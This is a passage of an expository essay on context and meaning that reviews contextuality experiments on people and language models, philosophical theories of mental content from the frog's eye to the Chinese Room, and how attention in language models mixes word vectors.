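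The subtraction makes sense if we imagine matching up people from the four groups, so that one person from each is treated as a single individual who answered every pair. To produce the correlations, each of these imaginary individuals must change their answer to some question at least once. In the second case, each question gets 75 per cent yes answers in one pair and 50 per cent in the other, so at least a quarter of the individuals must change their answer to it. Over four questions, that adds up to an average of at least one change per individual, which is as many as the correlations require. In the first case, the frequencies require no changes, but the correlations still do. The theory defines contextuality as the changes that the correlations require beyond those that the frequencies require.

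Researchers usually report how far the result is above or below the threshold, which I'll call *D*. A positive *D* means that the answers are contextual. The threshold is 2 for four questions, so *D* = *S* − Δ − 2. It is 1 for three questions asked in three pairs, and 0 for two questions asked in both orders.

### Experiments with people

Several teams had reported contextuality in human judgements before anyone subtracted direct influence. In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) reanalysed those teams' data and similar data from other studies, and found no contextuality.

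One of these studies seemed to violate the CHSH inequality. Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo had asked 81 people to pick an animal from one pair (horse and bear, or tiger and cat) and a sound from another (growls and whinnies, or snorts and meows). The largest sum of the correlations was 2.42. But people chose the tiger 86 per cent of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, and only 23 per cent when they were snorts and meows, because cats meow. The shifts in the averages add up to 3.78, which makes *D* −3.357.

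The other data gave the same verdict:

- **Opinion polls.** Wang and colleagues had collected 73 pairs of questions, each asked in both orders. In one, 42 per cent of people agreed that many white people dislike black people when that question came first, and 54 per cent when it followed the reverse question. *D* for this pair was −0.406. It was positive for only six pairs, and chance could easily explain those.
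- **An ambiguous drawing.** About 50 people in each of three groups said which surface of a staircase looked nearer, at several angles of tilt. *D* was −1.233.
- **Ambiguous phrases.** Between 61 and 65 people interpreted each of 23 phrases such as "apple chip", after seeing words that hinted at one meaning or another. *D* ranged from −2.882 to −0.418.
- **Visual matching.** In seven experiments, usually with three people each, participants adjusted one figure to look like another, over 1,000 to 2,000 trials per person. *D* was never positive, however the researchers divided the measurements into two classes.

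Context affected the answers in these studies, often a great deal. Dzhafarov and colleagues call contextuality in this everyday sense "trivial", since nobody should be surprised that an earlier question affects a later answer. They suggested that people's behaviour might never be contextual in the stricter sense.

About two years later, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) found evidence against that suggestion in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*. They reasoned that the correlations in earlier experiments had been too weak to outweigh the direct influences, so they designed an experiment to make the correlations as strong as possible. It used four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. The instructions described Gerda as beautiful and kind, the Snow Queen as beautiful and evil, the old Finn woman as unattractive and kind, and the Troll as unattractive and evil. Each of 1,799 people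 then chose a character and a quality that matched the story. They chose either between Gerda and the Troll or between the Snow Queen and the Finn woman, and either between "beautiful" and "unattractive" or between "kind" and "evil". Each person was given one of the four possible combinations of these choices.

If everyone follows the instructions, the correlations are 1, 1, 1 and −1, as in the worked example. Over 8 per cent of participants chose incorrectly. For the 1,652 who chose correctly, *S* was 4, the shifts added up to 1.548, and *D* was 0.452 (99.99 per cent confidence interval 0.226 to 0.668). For all participants, *D* was 0.279 (0.008 to 0.506).

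The instructions fix the correlations but not the result, because *D* also depends on how popular each character is in each pair. Cervantes and Dzhafarov show that moving 7 per cent of the people in each group from one correct pair to the other could have brought *D* down to −0.004. If the popularity of the choices were random, about two-thirds of the possible outcomes would not be contextual.

Basieva and colleagues extended the design to six experiments. All 6,192 participants took part in every experiment but saw only one pair of choices in each. In one experiment, they advised a character called Alice on ordering two courses out of three: soup or salad, burger or beans, cake or coffee. Alice wanted one high-calorie course and one low-calorie course, and the computer rejected any other combination. No fixed choice of three dishes can satisfy her for every pair of courses, because each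 dish is either high-calorie or low-calorie, so at least two must match.

| Experiment | What Alice wants | Number of questions | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | one high-calorie course, one low-calorie | 3 | 1.361 |
| Clothes | one plain garment, one fancy | 3 | 1.440 |
| Presents | one expensive present, one cheap | 3 | 1.548 |
| Exercises | one hard exercise, one easy | 3 | 1.223 |
| Directions | two paths in similar directions | 4 | 0.758 |
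| Coloured figures | two figures of similar colour | 4 | −0.984 |

The correlations were again as strong as possible, so *D* would have been 2 in every experiment without direct influence. In the meals experiment, about 35 per cent of people chose soup in both pairs, but 34 per cent chose cake with a main course and 65 per cent chose it with a starter. This change in the share choosing cake accounts for most of the amount subtracted for direct influence. In the last experiment, the popularity of the figures changed so much from pair to pair that direct influence was enough to explain the answers.

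These results describe groups, since no one person answered more than one pair in an experiment. In *True contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment*, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2018) looked for contextuality within individuals. Three graduate students, one of them Cervantes, saw two circles on a screen and said where the dot in each circle was. Each dot was either in the centre or slightly to the left, right, top or bottom. The five positions in each circle make 25 contexts, and every student did about 380 trials in each of 20 to 23 sessions, which gave about 300 trials per context.

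With five possible answers, Cervantes and Dzhafarov used a different criterion. They compared how often a student gave each answer about a given dot in two contexts, for instance 10, 20, 20, 50 and 0 per cent in one and 30, 30, 10, 20 and 10 per cent in the other. One distribution "nominally dominates" the other if it has the lower percentage for no more than one answer. Neither dominates in this example. A theorem of the theory implies that data containing any such pair of distributions are contextual. All three students' data contained such pairs, as did all 100,000 random resamplings of each student's data.

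This result is harder to interpret than the others. The criterion can be applied to each dot separately, so it doesn't use the correlations between answers. It also requires direct influence, because if the frequencies did not change between contexts, each distribution would dominate the other. In the yes/no experiments, direct influence counts against contextuality. In an earlier version of the study, where people said only whether each dot was in the centre, the data showed no contextuality under the same theory. People presumably see the dots in much the same way in both versions, so the result seems to depend on how many answers the researchers offer.

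### Tests on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions as a person, and far more of them. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, tested BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on nearly 52 million examples built from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia. Each example mentions two things, such as an apple and a strawberry, and has three sentences: "One of them is red and the same one is round", "One of them is round and the same one is sweet", and "One of them is sweet and the *other* one is red". The three sentences can't all be true, because the first two imply that the red one is sweet, which contradicts the third.

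Lo and colleagues hid the noun at the start of each sentence and recorded the probability BERT assigned to each possible noun. By the criterion of Contextuality-by-Default, 71.1 per cent of the examples were contextual. Only 0.148 per cent were contextual by the stricter criterion of a rival theory based on sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics.

The large percentage is little evidence about BERT, because the correlations come from the researchers' template. BERT fills in only one word per sentence, and the phrases "the same one" and "the other one" determine the rest, so the model contributes only three probabilities. It often gives the same noun a much higher probability in all three sentences, which puts Δ very near the borderline of 2. For example, the nouns "series" and "sheep", with the adjectives "regular", "single" and "famous", counted as contextual with a Δ of 1.999.

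*D* is highest when BERT gives the two nouns equal probabilities. Under the stricter criterion, an example is contextual only if all three of its probabilities lie between about 42 and 58 per cent. Accordingly, among the 1 per cent of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, such as "railroad" and "railway", the proportion of contextual examples rose to 81.8 per cent under the looser criterion and 0.5 per cent under the stricter one. A program that ignored the sentences and chose between the nouns by tossing a fair coin would get the highest possible score on every example. So the scores can't show that BERT is sensitive to context in the ordinary sense.

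Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues later gave the animal task to ChatGPT and Gemini in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025). They ran it 81 times with each of two prompts, one of which encouraged imaginative answers. The sums of the correlations were 2.25 and 3.09 for ChatGPT and 2.12 and 4 for Gemini. When the researchers led each model through the questions in a single conversation, the sum was 4 for both. They conclude that human and artificial minds have developed similar quantum-like structures, in which a combination of words can't be separated into independent parts.

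They did not subtract direct influence. With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT chose "growls" in 48 per cent of runs when the animals were a horse and a bear, and in every run when they were a tiger and a cat. Its averages shifted by 3.75 in total, and subtracting that shift gives 2.25 − 3.75 = −1.5, far below 2. For the other prompt, one row of the published probabilities conflicts with the published correlation, but the result is below zero whichever is used. Dzhafarov and colleagues found that the human data fail in the same way. The models' answers resemble people's because both reflect the facts that tigers growl and cats meow.

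In a comment on the paper, Sienicki (2026) argues that calculating a CHSH sum from answers to prompts isn't a Bell test. Physicists running a Bell test take care to keep whatever determines the outcomes independent of their choice of what to measure. But a chatbot's internal state depends on the prompt, which contains that choice. Sienicki also objects to describing a sum of 4 as stronger entanglement, since it exceeds the quantum limit of 2.83. A closer imitation of the physics would use isolated copies of a model, choose the questions at random, and report the uncertainty of the results.

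However, we can predict the result of that experiment. The copies would be ordinary programs with no information about each other's questions, and Bell's theorem implies that such programs can't exceed 2 on average, however well or badly they understand the questions. They could exceed 2 only by luck in a small sample or because information leaked between them.

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) did use separate copies in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*. Each copy received a persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver, and interpreted a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". The researchers ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models, varying the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Of 1,621 combinations of model, words and settings, 35.6 per cent gave a value above 2. The variation in this value within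 a model had little relation to the model's scores for knowledge, avoiding false statements or spotting nonsense.

They conclude from this that the prompt and the settings help constitute what a model understands, that nobody can fully explain a model's interpretations by finding fixed meanings in its internal states, and that safety measures which don't take account of context can't be enough. The evidence is too weak for these claims. Each combination had only ten trials, and the most common value was close to 2, so a few stray answers could push many results above 2. They also don't report subtracting direct influence, although their group's earlier paper, *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), warned that it might be responsible for values above 2. The last two conclusions may well be true for other reasons.

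### What a positive result shows

When a well-run experiment gives a positive *D*, no single list of answers, adjusted only as much as the changes in frequency require, could have produced the data. Cervantes and Dzhafarov compare this property of the answers to being the brightest star in the sky. A star can lose that distinction when another star flares up, even though the star itself hasn't changed. In the same way, they say, a random variable is identified partly by the other variables that occur with it, and no causal influence needs to pass between them.

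The test reveals very little about how a person arrived at the answers. Basieva and colleagues show that an ordinary, non-quantum model can fit the results of their three-question experiments exactly. In the model, each participant has an initial inclination about all three choices, fixed before seeing the question. The participant follows it if Alice's rule permits, and otherwise picks one of the permitted pairs at random. Basieva and colleagues stress that contextuality analysis does not predict behaviour. In physics, too, researchers use quantum theory to work out whether a system is contextual, not the other way round.

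The experiments also have little bearing on Gershenson's thesis that everything is determined by its context. A positive result applies only to one set of answers, and Basieva and colleagues got a negative one for the coloured figures with almost the same design. Negative results don't refute the thesis, because they are compatible with very strong dependence on context of the ordinary kind. The tiger's popularity fell from 86 to 23 per cent in an experiment with no contextuality, while the popularity of soup hardly changed in the meals experiment, which had a good deal of contextuality. The effect of the photographer and the botanist on whether people call Pia's leaves green would also count as direct influence, which the theory subtracts. Because the researchers choose all the questions and pairs beforehand, the test can't show whether the factors that affect meaning could be listed in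 general.

The test is no better as a sign of understanding. Suppose a machine stores the Snow Queen's story as a table of four characters and their qualities. It tosses a fair coin to choose a character and looks up the matching quality. Its correlations are 1, 1, 1 and −1, its averages never shift, and its *D* is 2, the highest possible. A class of children who know the story by heart and all prefer the same character and quality in each pair would get a *D* of zero or less.

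## How context fixes what a mental state is about

A machine could correctly answer questions about the Snow Queen by looking up her qualities in a table, but few people would say that it was thinking about her. Philosophers of mind ask what makes a state of a brain or a machine about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. Many think that context is part of what makes it so, just as a committee's rules are part of what makes a raised hand a vote. They disagree over whether the relevant context is the creature's history, its present surroundings or the people who interpret it.

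### The frog and the pellet

Much of the discussion concerns frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they moved small objects inside a metal bowl in front of its eye. The four kinds of fibre they found respond to sharp contrasts, moving edges, dimming, and small dark objects with curved outlines. The fibres for small dark objects don't respond when someone waves a colour photograph of grass and flowers. They respond strongly when a fly-sized object moves across the photograph, but not when the two move together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also report that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and that it will jump at a piece of dangled meat.

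Gershenson argues that a frog makes no mistake when it swallows a lead pellet somebody has tossed at it, though it seems to. His reason is that frogs don't have our concept of a fly, so their mechanism "works perfectly" when they snap at anything small, dark and moving.

Gershenson is right that the frog needn't be thinking of flies. But a mechanism can work perfectly only if it has a job it could also do badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, frogs with damage to part of the brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs. Even if the mechanism's job is only to catch small dark moving objects, as his description suggests, those frogs are making a mistake, whether or not anyone is watching.

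The usual reply to views like Gershenson's is that a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything. On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Because the paper caused your state, it is one of the things the state represents, so you made no mistake. Every apparent mistake adds its own cause to the content, so the state comes to represent "a cat, or crumpled paper, or …", and there is little sense in which it is about cats. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

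### Functions and mistakes

To explain how mental states can be mistaken, several philosophers use the biological notion of a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for pumping, because only pumping helped animals survive. Most of these philosophers hold that a part's function is whatever past selection favoured parts of its kind for doing. A heart that can't pump therefore still has the function of pumping, and doctors can call it defective. This standard comes from history and doesn't depend on anybody's approval. If brain states have functions too, they can fail in the same way, and some of their failures will be errors.

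Fred Dretske starts from natural signs. The ringing of a doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button, provided nothing else makes it ring. If a short circuit sets it off, the ringing doesn't indicate this at all, so a natural sign can't be false. Dretske proposes that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can then misrepresent, because things don't always perform their functions.

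Dretske found a difficulty in the case of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like a mistake about oxygen, but we could also say that the magnets' function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

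In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Because such a creature can always learn more cues, the state's function can't be to indicate a fixed list of cues instead of the thing itself. On this view, an inborn detector like the frog's has no definite content. Jerry Fodor objected that errors would become possible only once learning had ended, and that nothing marks where it ends. Dretske later dropped the requirement, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

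Ruth Millikan argues that a mental state represents the condition that had to hold for the systems that use it to do what they were selected for. A frog's prey-catching system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state it uses represents frog food. A state doesn't have to be reliable to represent something. A beaver's tail slap, which warns other beavers, can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as enough slaps have come when there was danger.

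Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Selection can't have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never responded to it. A pellet and a fly of the same size and shade affect the system in the same way. It responds to things that are small, dark and moving, and Neander concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

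The table shows whether the frog's state would be right or wrong according to four views of its content. The hand triggers the state only in a frog with brain damage.

| What the state represents | A fly | An edible beetle | A lead pellet | A hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it | right | right | right | right |
| A small dark moving thing (Neander) | right | right | right | wrong |
| Frog food (Millikan) | right | right | wrong | wrong |
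| A fly | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Fodor argued that an appeal to selection can't settle whether a frog's mental state is about flies or about small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond are flies, snapping at either is equally useful. The standard answer is that selection favours a trait for the effect that causes its success, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound.

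This answer doesn't settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, though. The frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog, which helped it breed. Every link in this chain contributed to the detector's success, and the two philosophers attach the content to different links.

Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily walk into a crowd of them to reach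 a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and asks how else an animal could represent something as food, since it cannot see that something is nutritious.

I think both descriptions state real facts about the animals' ancestors, and which is better depends on what we want to explain. Neander's is more useful for explaining how a frog sees, while an explanation of why frogs have such eyes has to mention food. Few philosophers have found this answer satisfying. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that no proposed solution is convincing.

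### Alike inside, different outside

People can think about things that frogs can't, and their surroundings seem to help determine what those thoughts are about too. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst as water does. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar₁ on Earth and his counterpart Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Putnam argues that when they say "water", Oscar₁ is talking about H₂O and Oscar₂ is talking about XYZ.

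Putnam bases his view on how people explain words like "water". If someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", she means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff that people around her usually call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take research. If Oscar₁ had come across some XYZ in 1750 and called it water, he would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

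A living Oscar₂ could not be an exact duplicate, since human bodies are mostly water, but Putnam has other examples. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because he belongs to a language community in which some people can tell the two trees apart. On a Twin Earth where people had swapped the two words, his duplicate would use "elm" to talk about beeches.

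Tyler Burge made a similar argument in 1979 with an everyday example. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man gives up his false belief. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same private history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There his belief would be true, but it would not be about arthritis, because the word means something different in that community.

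Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, applies the same reasoning to a soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the machine enters a certain internal state and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it in that state, and we call those cases mistakes only because its makers and owners want quarters. Dennett then imagines the machine being shipped to Panama. A standard machine can't tell the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. In Panama the machine works exactly as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

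Dennett also thinks, as Millikan would, that the timing of the change depends on whether someone chose the machine for its new job. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing, though the authorities may soon find a use for it.

Putnam, Burge and Dennett share an argument with roughly these steps:

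1. Two thinkers or machines, or the same one in two settings, can be alike inside.
2. Their states can still be about different things, or be right and wrong in different cases.
3. If the inside alone determined what a state was about, things that were alike inside would have states about the same things.
4. So the inside alone doesn't determine what a state is about.

If we hold the inner state *x* fixed in *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v* and change the context *c*, the content *v* changes. The dependence is constitutive, because nothing inside the head or the machine has to change first. Philosophers call this view externalism about content, and most now seem to accept some form of it. "We're all externalists now," Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman. The view differs from Clark and Chalmers's claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, since nobody thinks that the lakes of Twin Earth are part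 of Oscar₂'s mind.

The claim that the Oscars' words differed in 1750 is the step most open to question. Dennett describes a tribe whose members say "glug" for the invisible, explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. If they came across acetylene, a related gas, and called it "glug", Dennett thinks there would be no answer to whether they were wrong until they learned some chemistry, because their past use doesn't settle whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that family. If so, perhaps "water" also had no definite boundary in 1750. But other examples don't depend on chemistry. When Oscar₁ misses his wife, he misses a woman on Earth, and Oscar₂, who has never met her, misses someone else.

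### What the twins share

Some philosophers accept all this but think psychology also needs a kind of content that the twins share. They call it narrow content, as opposed to the wide content that depends on surroundings. When the two Oscars are thirsty, they go to the tap for the same reason, and it would be odd if a psychologist had to know what the water is made of to explain why. Fodor argued more generally that sciences explain by causes, so they should classify things by their causal powers, and that the twins' thoughts have the same causal powers.

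Fodor once proposed describing narrow content as a rule that takes a context and gives a wide content, much like Kaplan's character for "I". Both Oscars have the same rule, perhaps "the liquid in the lakes around here", which picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. This account fits the thirsty twins well but is harder to apply to Putnam's elms and beeches. If his ideas of the two trees are the same, their rules must be the same too, unless the rules mention the words "elm" and "beech".

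The argument from causal powers also has a weakness, because biologists often classify things by history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we went by causal powers alone, the failed kidneys of people on dialysis wouldn't count as kidneys. Putnam objects that jealousy, as we ordinarily understand it, already depends on something outside the head, since we usually say that a man can be jealous of someone only if that person exists. A psychologist who wanted only narrow states would have to redefine jealousy so that a man could be jealous of a hallucination.

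Narrow content can still be useful. We can use it to explain why someone walks to the tap, and use wide content to explain why what they say about water is true. But defenders of narrow content rarely deny that wide content exists, so few of them reject the conclusion that what our thoughts are about depends partly on our surroundings.

### A man without a past

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman case counts against theories that rely on history. Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact replica of himself. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so nothing in him has a function in the sense that Millikan, Neander and Dretske use. On their theories, he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions when he first appears.

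Many people find this very hard to believe, though some of it is uncontroversial. Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, because it wasn't his, and he would be wrong to think that he is going home to his wife.

Dretske tries to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts by describing another accident. A storm in a junkyard throws together a molecule-for-molecule replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We want to say the gauge is broken, but nobody designed it to measure fuel, so Dretske thinks we have no basis for saying it doesn't work. Millikan and Neander reply instead that their theories describe what intentionality actually is, just as chemists discovered what water is. XYZ can look like water without being water, and Swampman may likewise look like a thinker without being one.

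The comparison with water is less convincing than it seems, because we could check that XYZ differs from water by analysing it. Nothing about Swampman now would distinguish him from Davidson, so we could conclude that their mental states differ only if we already agreed that history matters. Also, if Swampman's brain gives him a sensation of red, as Davidson's would, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which already looks like a state with content. Dretske replies that experience depends on content too, so Swampman has neither experience nor content.

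Still, the case may be less damaging to Dretske than to the others, because he lets functions come from individual learning. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. Swampman, likewise, could begin to have beliefs as he learned his way around. The case doesn't threaten the claim that present surroundings matter. When Swampman steps out of the way of a car, the car in front of him, not anything in Davidson's past, makes us want to say he saw it.

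### The Chinese Room

John Searle, who had argued that literal meaning depends on a background of abilities and assumptions, used a different thought experiment to argue about machines. His *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to researchers such as Roger Schank of Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In his later version of the thought experiment, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in more symbols, which he doesn't know are questions. By following the instructions, he passes out symbols that are good answers. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word.

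The man does what a computer does, which is to handle symbols according to their shapes. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't come to understand Chinese by running the program either. He later set out the reasoning in this form:

1. Programs are purely formal: they specify operations on symbols by their shape, or syntax.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
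4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

The argument depends on the claim about syntax, which the story of the room supports. Searle held that brains are machines and that their biological workings cause intentionality, so he didn't conclude that machines can't think. He also held that anything else with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a set of written steps for playing chess that a person could carry out without knowing the game. Someone in a locked room could win at chess this way while thinking "N–QB7" was meaningless. It seems reasonable to say that the person doesn't know how to play, but that something is playing chess well.

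The **systems reply**, one of the best-known replies to Searle, can be read as a claim about context. Its defenders say that understanding of Chinese belongs to the whole system, which includes the man, the rules, the boxes and his notes, rather than to the man alone. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

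This answer works only if the man would know about any understanding that went on inside him. David Cole gives a reason to doubt that he would. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and that none of them understands English. They might well find it absurd that their joint activity amounts to a person who does, but they would be wrong. So we can't conclude from the man's ignorance that the system is ignorant, though this doesn't show that the system understands anything either.

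In the **robot reply**, the missing context is the world. The computer is put inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that hamburgers cause it to use the symbol for hamburgers, and it can fetch one. Searle answers that anyone who adds these causal links has conceded that the program isn't enough. He also thinks the links wouldn't help, because if the man in the Chinese room sat inside the robot, the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know that some of them came from hamburgers.

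Searle is right about the concession, and anyone who accepts Twin Earth should make it, since the same program could run in robots on both planets and be about different liquids. His further claim is more doubtful. On an externalist view, a state can be about hamburgers because of what causes it or what it is for, whether or not anyone inside can tell. Putnam didn't need to know what distinguishes elms to talk about them. Searle could reply that Putnam at least knew that "elm" is a word for a tree and could ask someone, while the man has neither that knowledge nor anyone to ask. That is true of the man, but it leaves open whether the robot as a whole is in his position or Putnam's.

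Searle later extended his conclusion from understanding to consciousness and intentionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the broader conclusion. Someone might think that a program could understand language without being conscious, or that a robot could have a dog's beliefs and desires without understanding language.

### Original and derived aboutness

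Searle's position rests on a distinction between derived and original intentionality. A shopping list is about milk because somebody uses it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, and Searle thinks only states of minds have it. When Dennett brought up the vending machine in a discussion of misrepresentation, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thinks we are in the same position as the machine, and offers a story to show it.

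Suppose you want to live in the 25th century and can do so only by hibernating until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after your capsule, so you build a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans, and bargain with other people's robots. It will set itself goals you never thought of, and some may conflict with yours. According to Searle, its plans and beliefs would still have only the intentionality they get from its role as your protector.

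But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals in much the same way, as machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot exists for somebody else's benefit, ours is derived too. Only natural selection would then have original intentionality, and it has no mind and represents nothing.

The two kinds of derivation differ, however. The shopping list is about milk because the shopper has milk in mind, so its content comes from a thought that already has content. Natural selection has no thoughts from which our mental states could get their content. If Millikan or Neander is right, the way selection shaped our brains explains how those states came to have content in the first place. So one can agree that we are products of selection and still call our intentionality original, as most defenders of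 function-based theories do. The robot is a harder case for Searle. Its first goals come from its builder, but after a century of learning and making its own plans, its purposes seem to owe more to its own history.

More importantly, Dennett argues that there may be no definite fact about what a mental state is about. Suppose Jones sees an animal on another planet that looks just like a horse but belongs to a different species, which Dennett calls a schmorse. Jones could wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse. Searle, Fodor and Dretske think there must be a fact about which he believes, however hard it is to find. Dennett thinks no deeper fact remains once we have described Jones's history, his habits and the interpretations that would make sense of them, so when two interpretations do equally well, neither is the true one. The same goes for the frog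 and for the machine on its way to Panama.

### An observer, or a history?

In most of these cases the content doesn't depend on an observer, although Gershenson says that observers give meaning to things, and Dennett's emphasis on interpretation can make him sound as if he agreed. An American tourist in Panama who assumes that the drinks machine is there to detect US quarters is wrong, because the franchise-holder installed it for quarter-balboas. The only people its content depends on are those who chose it and use it, and onlookers can be wrong about what they chose it for. The content of a frog's states depends on people even less, since frogs were catching insects long before anyone studied them. In 1750 the lakes of Twin Earth contained XYZ, though nobody there knew it.

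Dennett doesn't really disagree. He thinks we can't assign functions without assuming that things are well designed for something, and that there is no manual in which to look up the right answer. But he also says that if we refused to describe nature this way, we would miss a real pattern that lets us make predictions. If he held that interpretation creates all content, he would face the regress that Adams and Aizawa describe, since interpreting something is itself a state with content. He avoids the regress because selection shaped organisms without interpreting anything.

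An observer can choose to ask what the frog's eye responds to or what its tongue was good for catching. The two questions have different answers, but choosing a question doesn't make its answer true. Gershenson is therefore right that we can't find the frog's mistake by looking only at what happens inside it at that moment, but the standard for what counts as a mistake comes mostly from the lives of earlier frogs.

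These theories also rely on fewer factors than we would need to decide whether Pia's leaves are green. The factors include what selection or learning favoured a state for, what kinds of things are nearby, and how other members of a community use a word. Most of the theories have a rule, such as Putnam's, that something is water if it is the same liquid as the local samples. Applying that rule may take centuries of research, but that is no objection to it. The tribe in the marshes is more of a problem. Every sample they have met is both methane and a gaseous hydrocarbon, so something has to determine which kind of sameness counts before we can apply a rule about sameness to "glug".

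## How language models use context

A language model is a neural network that engineers have trained to predict what comes next in a passage. The tribe in the marshes had samples of the gas it called "glug", but a model trained only on text has just the words that people have written around "glug". Many models now take pictures as well. Given a prompt (the text someone feeds in), the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A chatbot writes its replies by choosing one token after another in this way. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions, and nobody specifies which features of a context matter.

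### Words and their company

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that we know a word by the company it keeps. A reader who read "they lit the glug above the marsh" and "the hut filled with glug and blew up" would soon work out that glug is a flammable gas. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) describes distributional semantics, the theory that a word's distribution across a large enough body of text can represent its meaning.

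Programs turn a word's distribution into a vector, a list of numbers. In a toy version with two numbers, the first could measure how often a word appears near words about water, and the second how often it appears near words about money. "River" might then be (2, 0), "loan" (0, 2) and "bank" (1, 1). Word2vec, a program from 2013, finds its vectors by training a small neural network on a prediction task, and it uses many more numbers, all unlabelled. These vectors improved results on many other tasks involving meaning, and *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* counts this improvement, more than success at prediction, as a partial vindication of the theory.

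Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether it means a river bank or a savings bank, so the vector fits neither sense well. *On Philomatics and Psychomatics for Combining Philosophy and Psychology with Mathematics* (2023) contrasts Word2vec with later models such as BERT and GPT, which compute a different vector for a word in each context. They do this with a mechanism called attention, the basis of most language models since 2017.

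### Attention

Attention mixes into each word's vector a share of the vectors of the words around it. Suppose a sentence contains "river" and then "bank", and ignore its other words. The new vector for "bank" takes three steps:

1. Score each word by its dot product with "bank", which means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up. "River" scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, and "bank" itself scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.
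2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual rule, called softmax, divides e to the power of each score by the sum of all such terms. Here the scores are equal, so each weight is ½.
3. Add up the vectors in these proportions: ½ × (1, 1) + ½ × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5).

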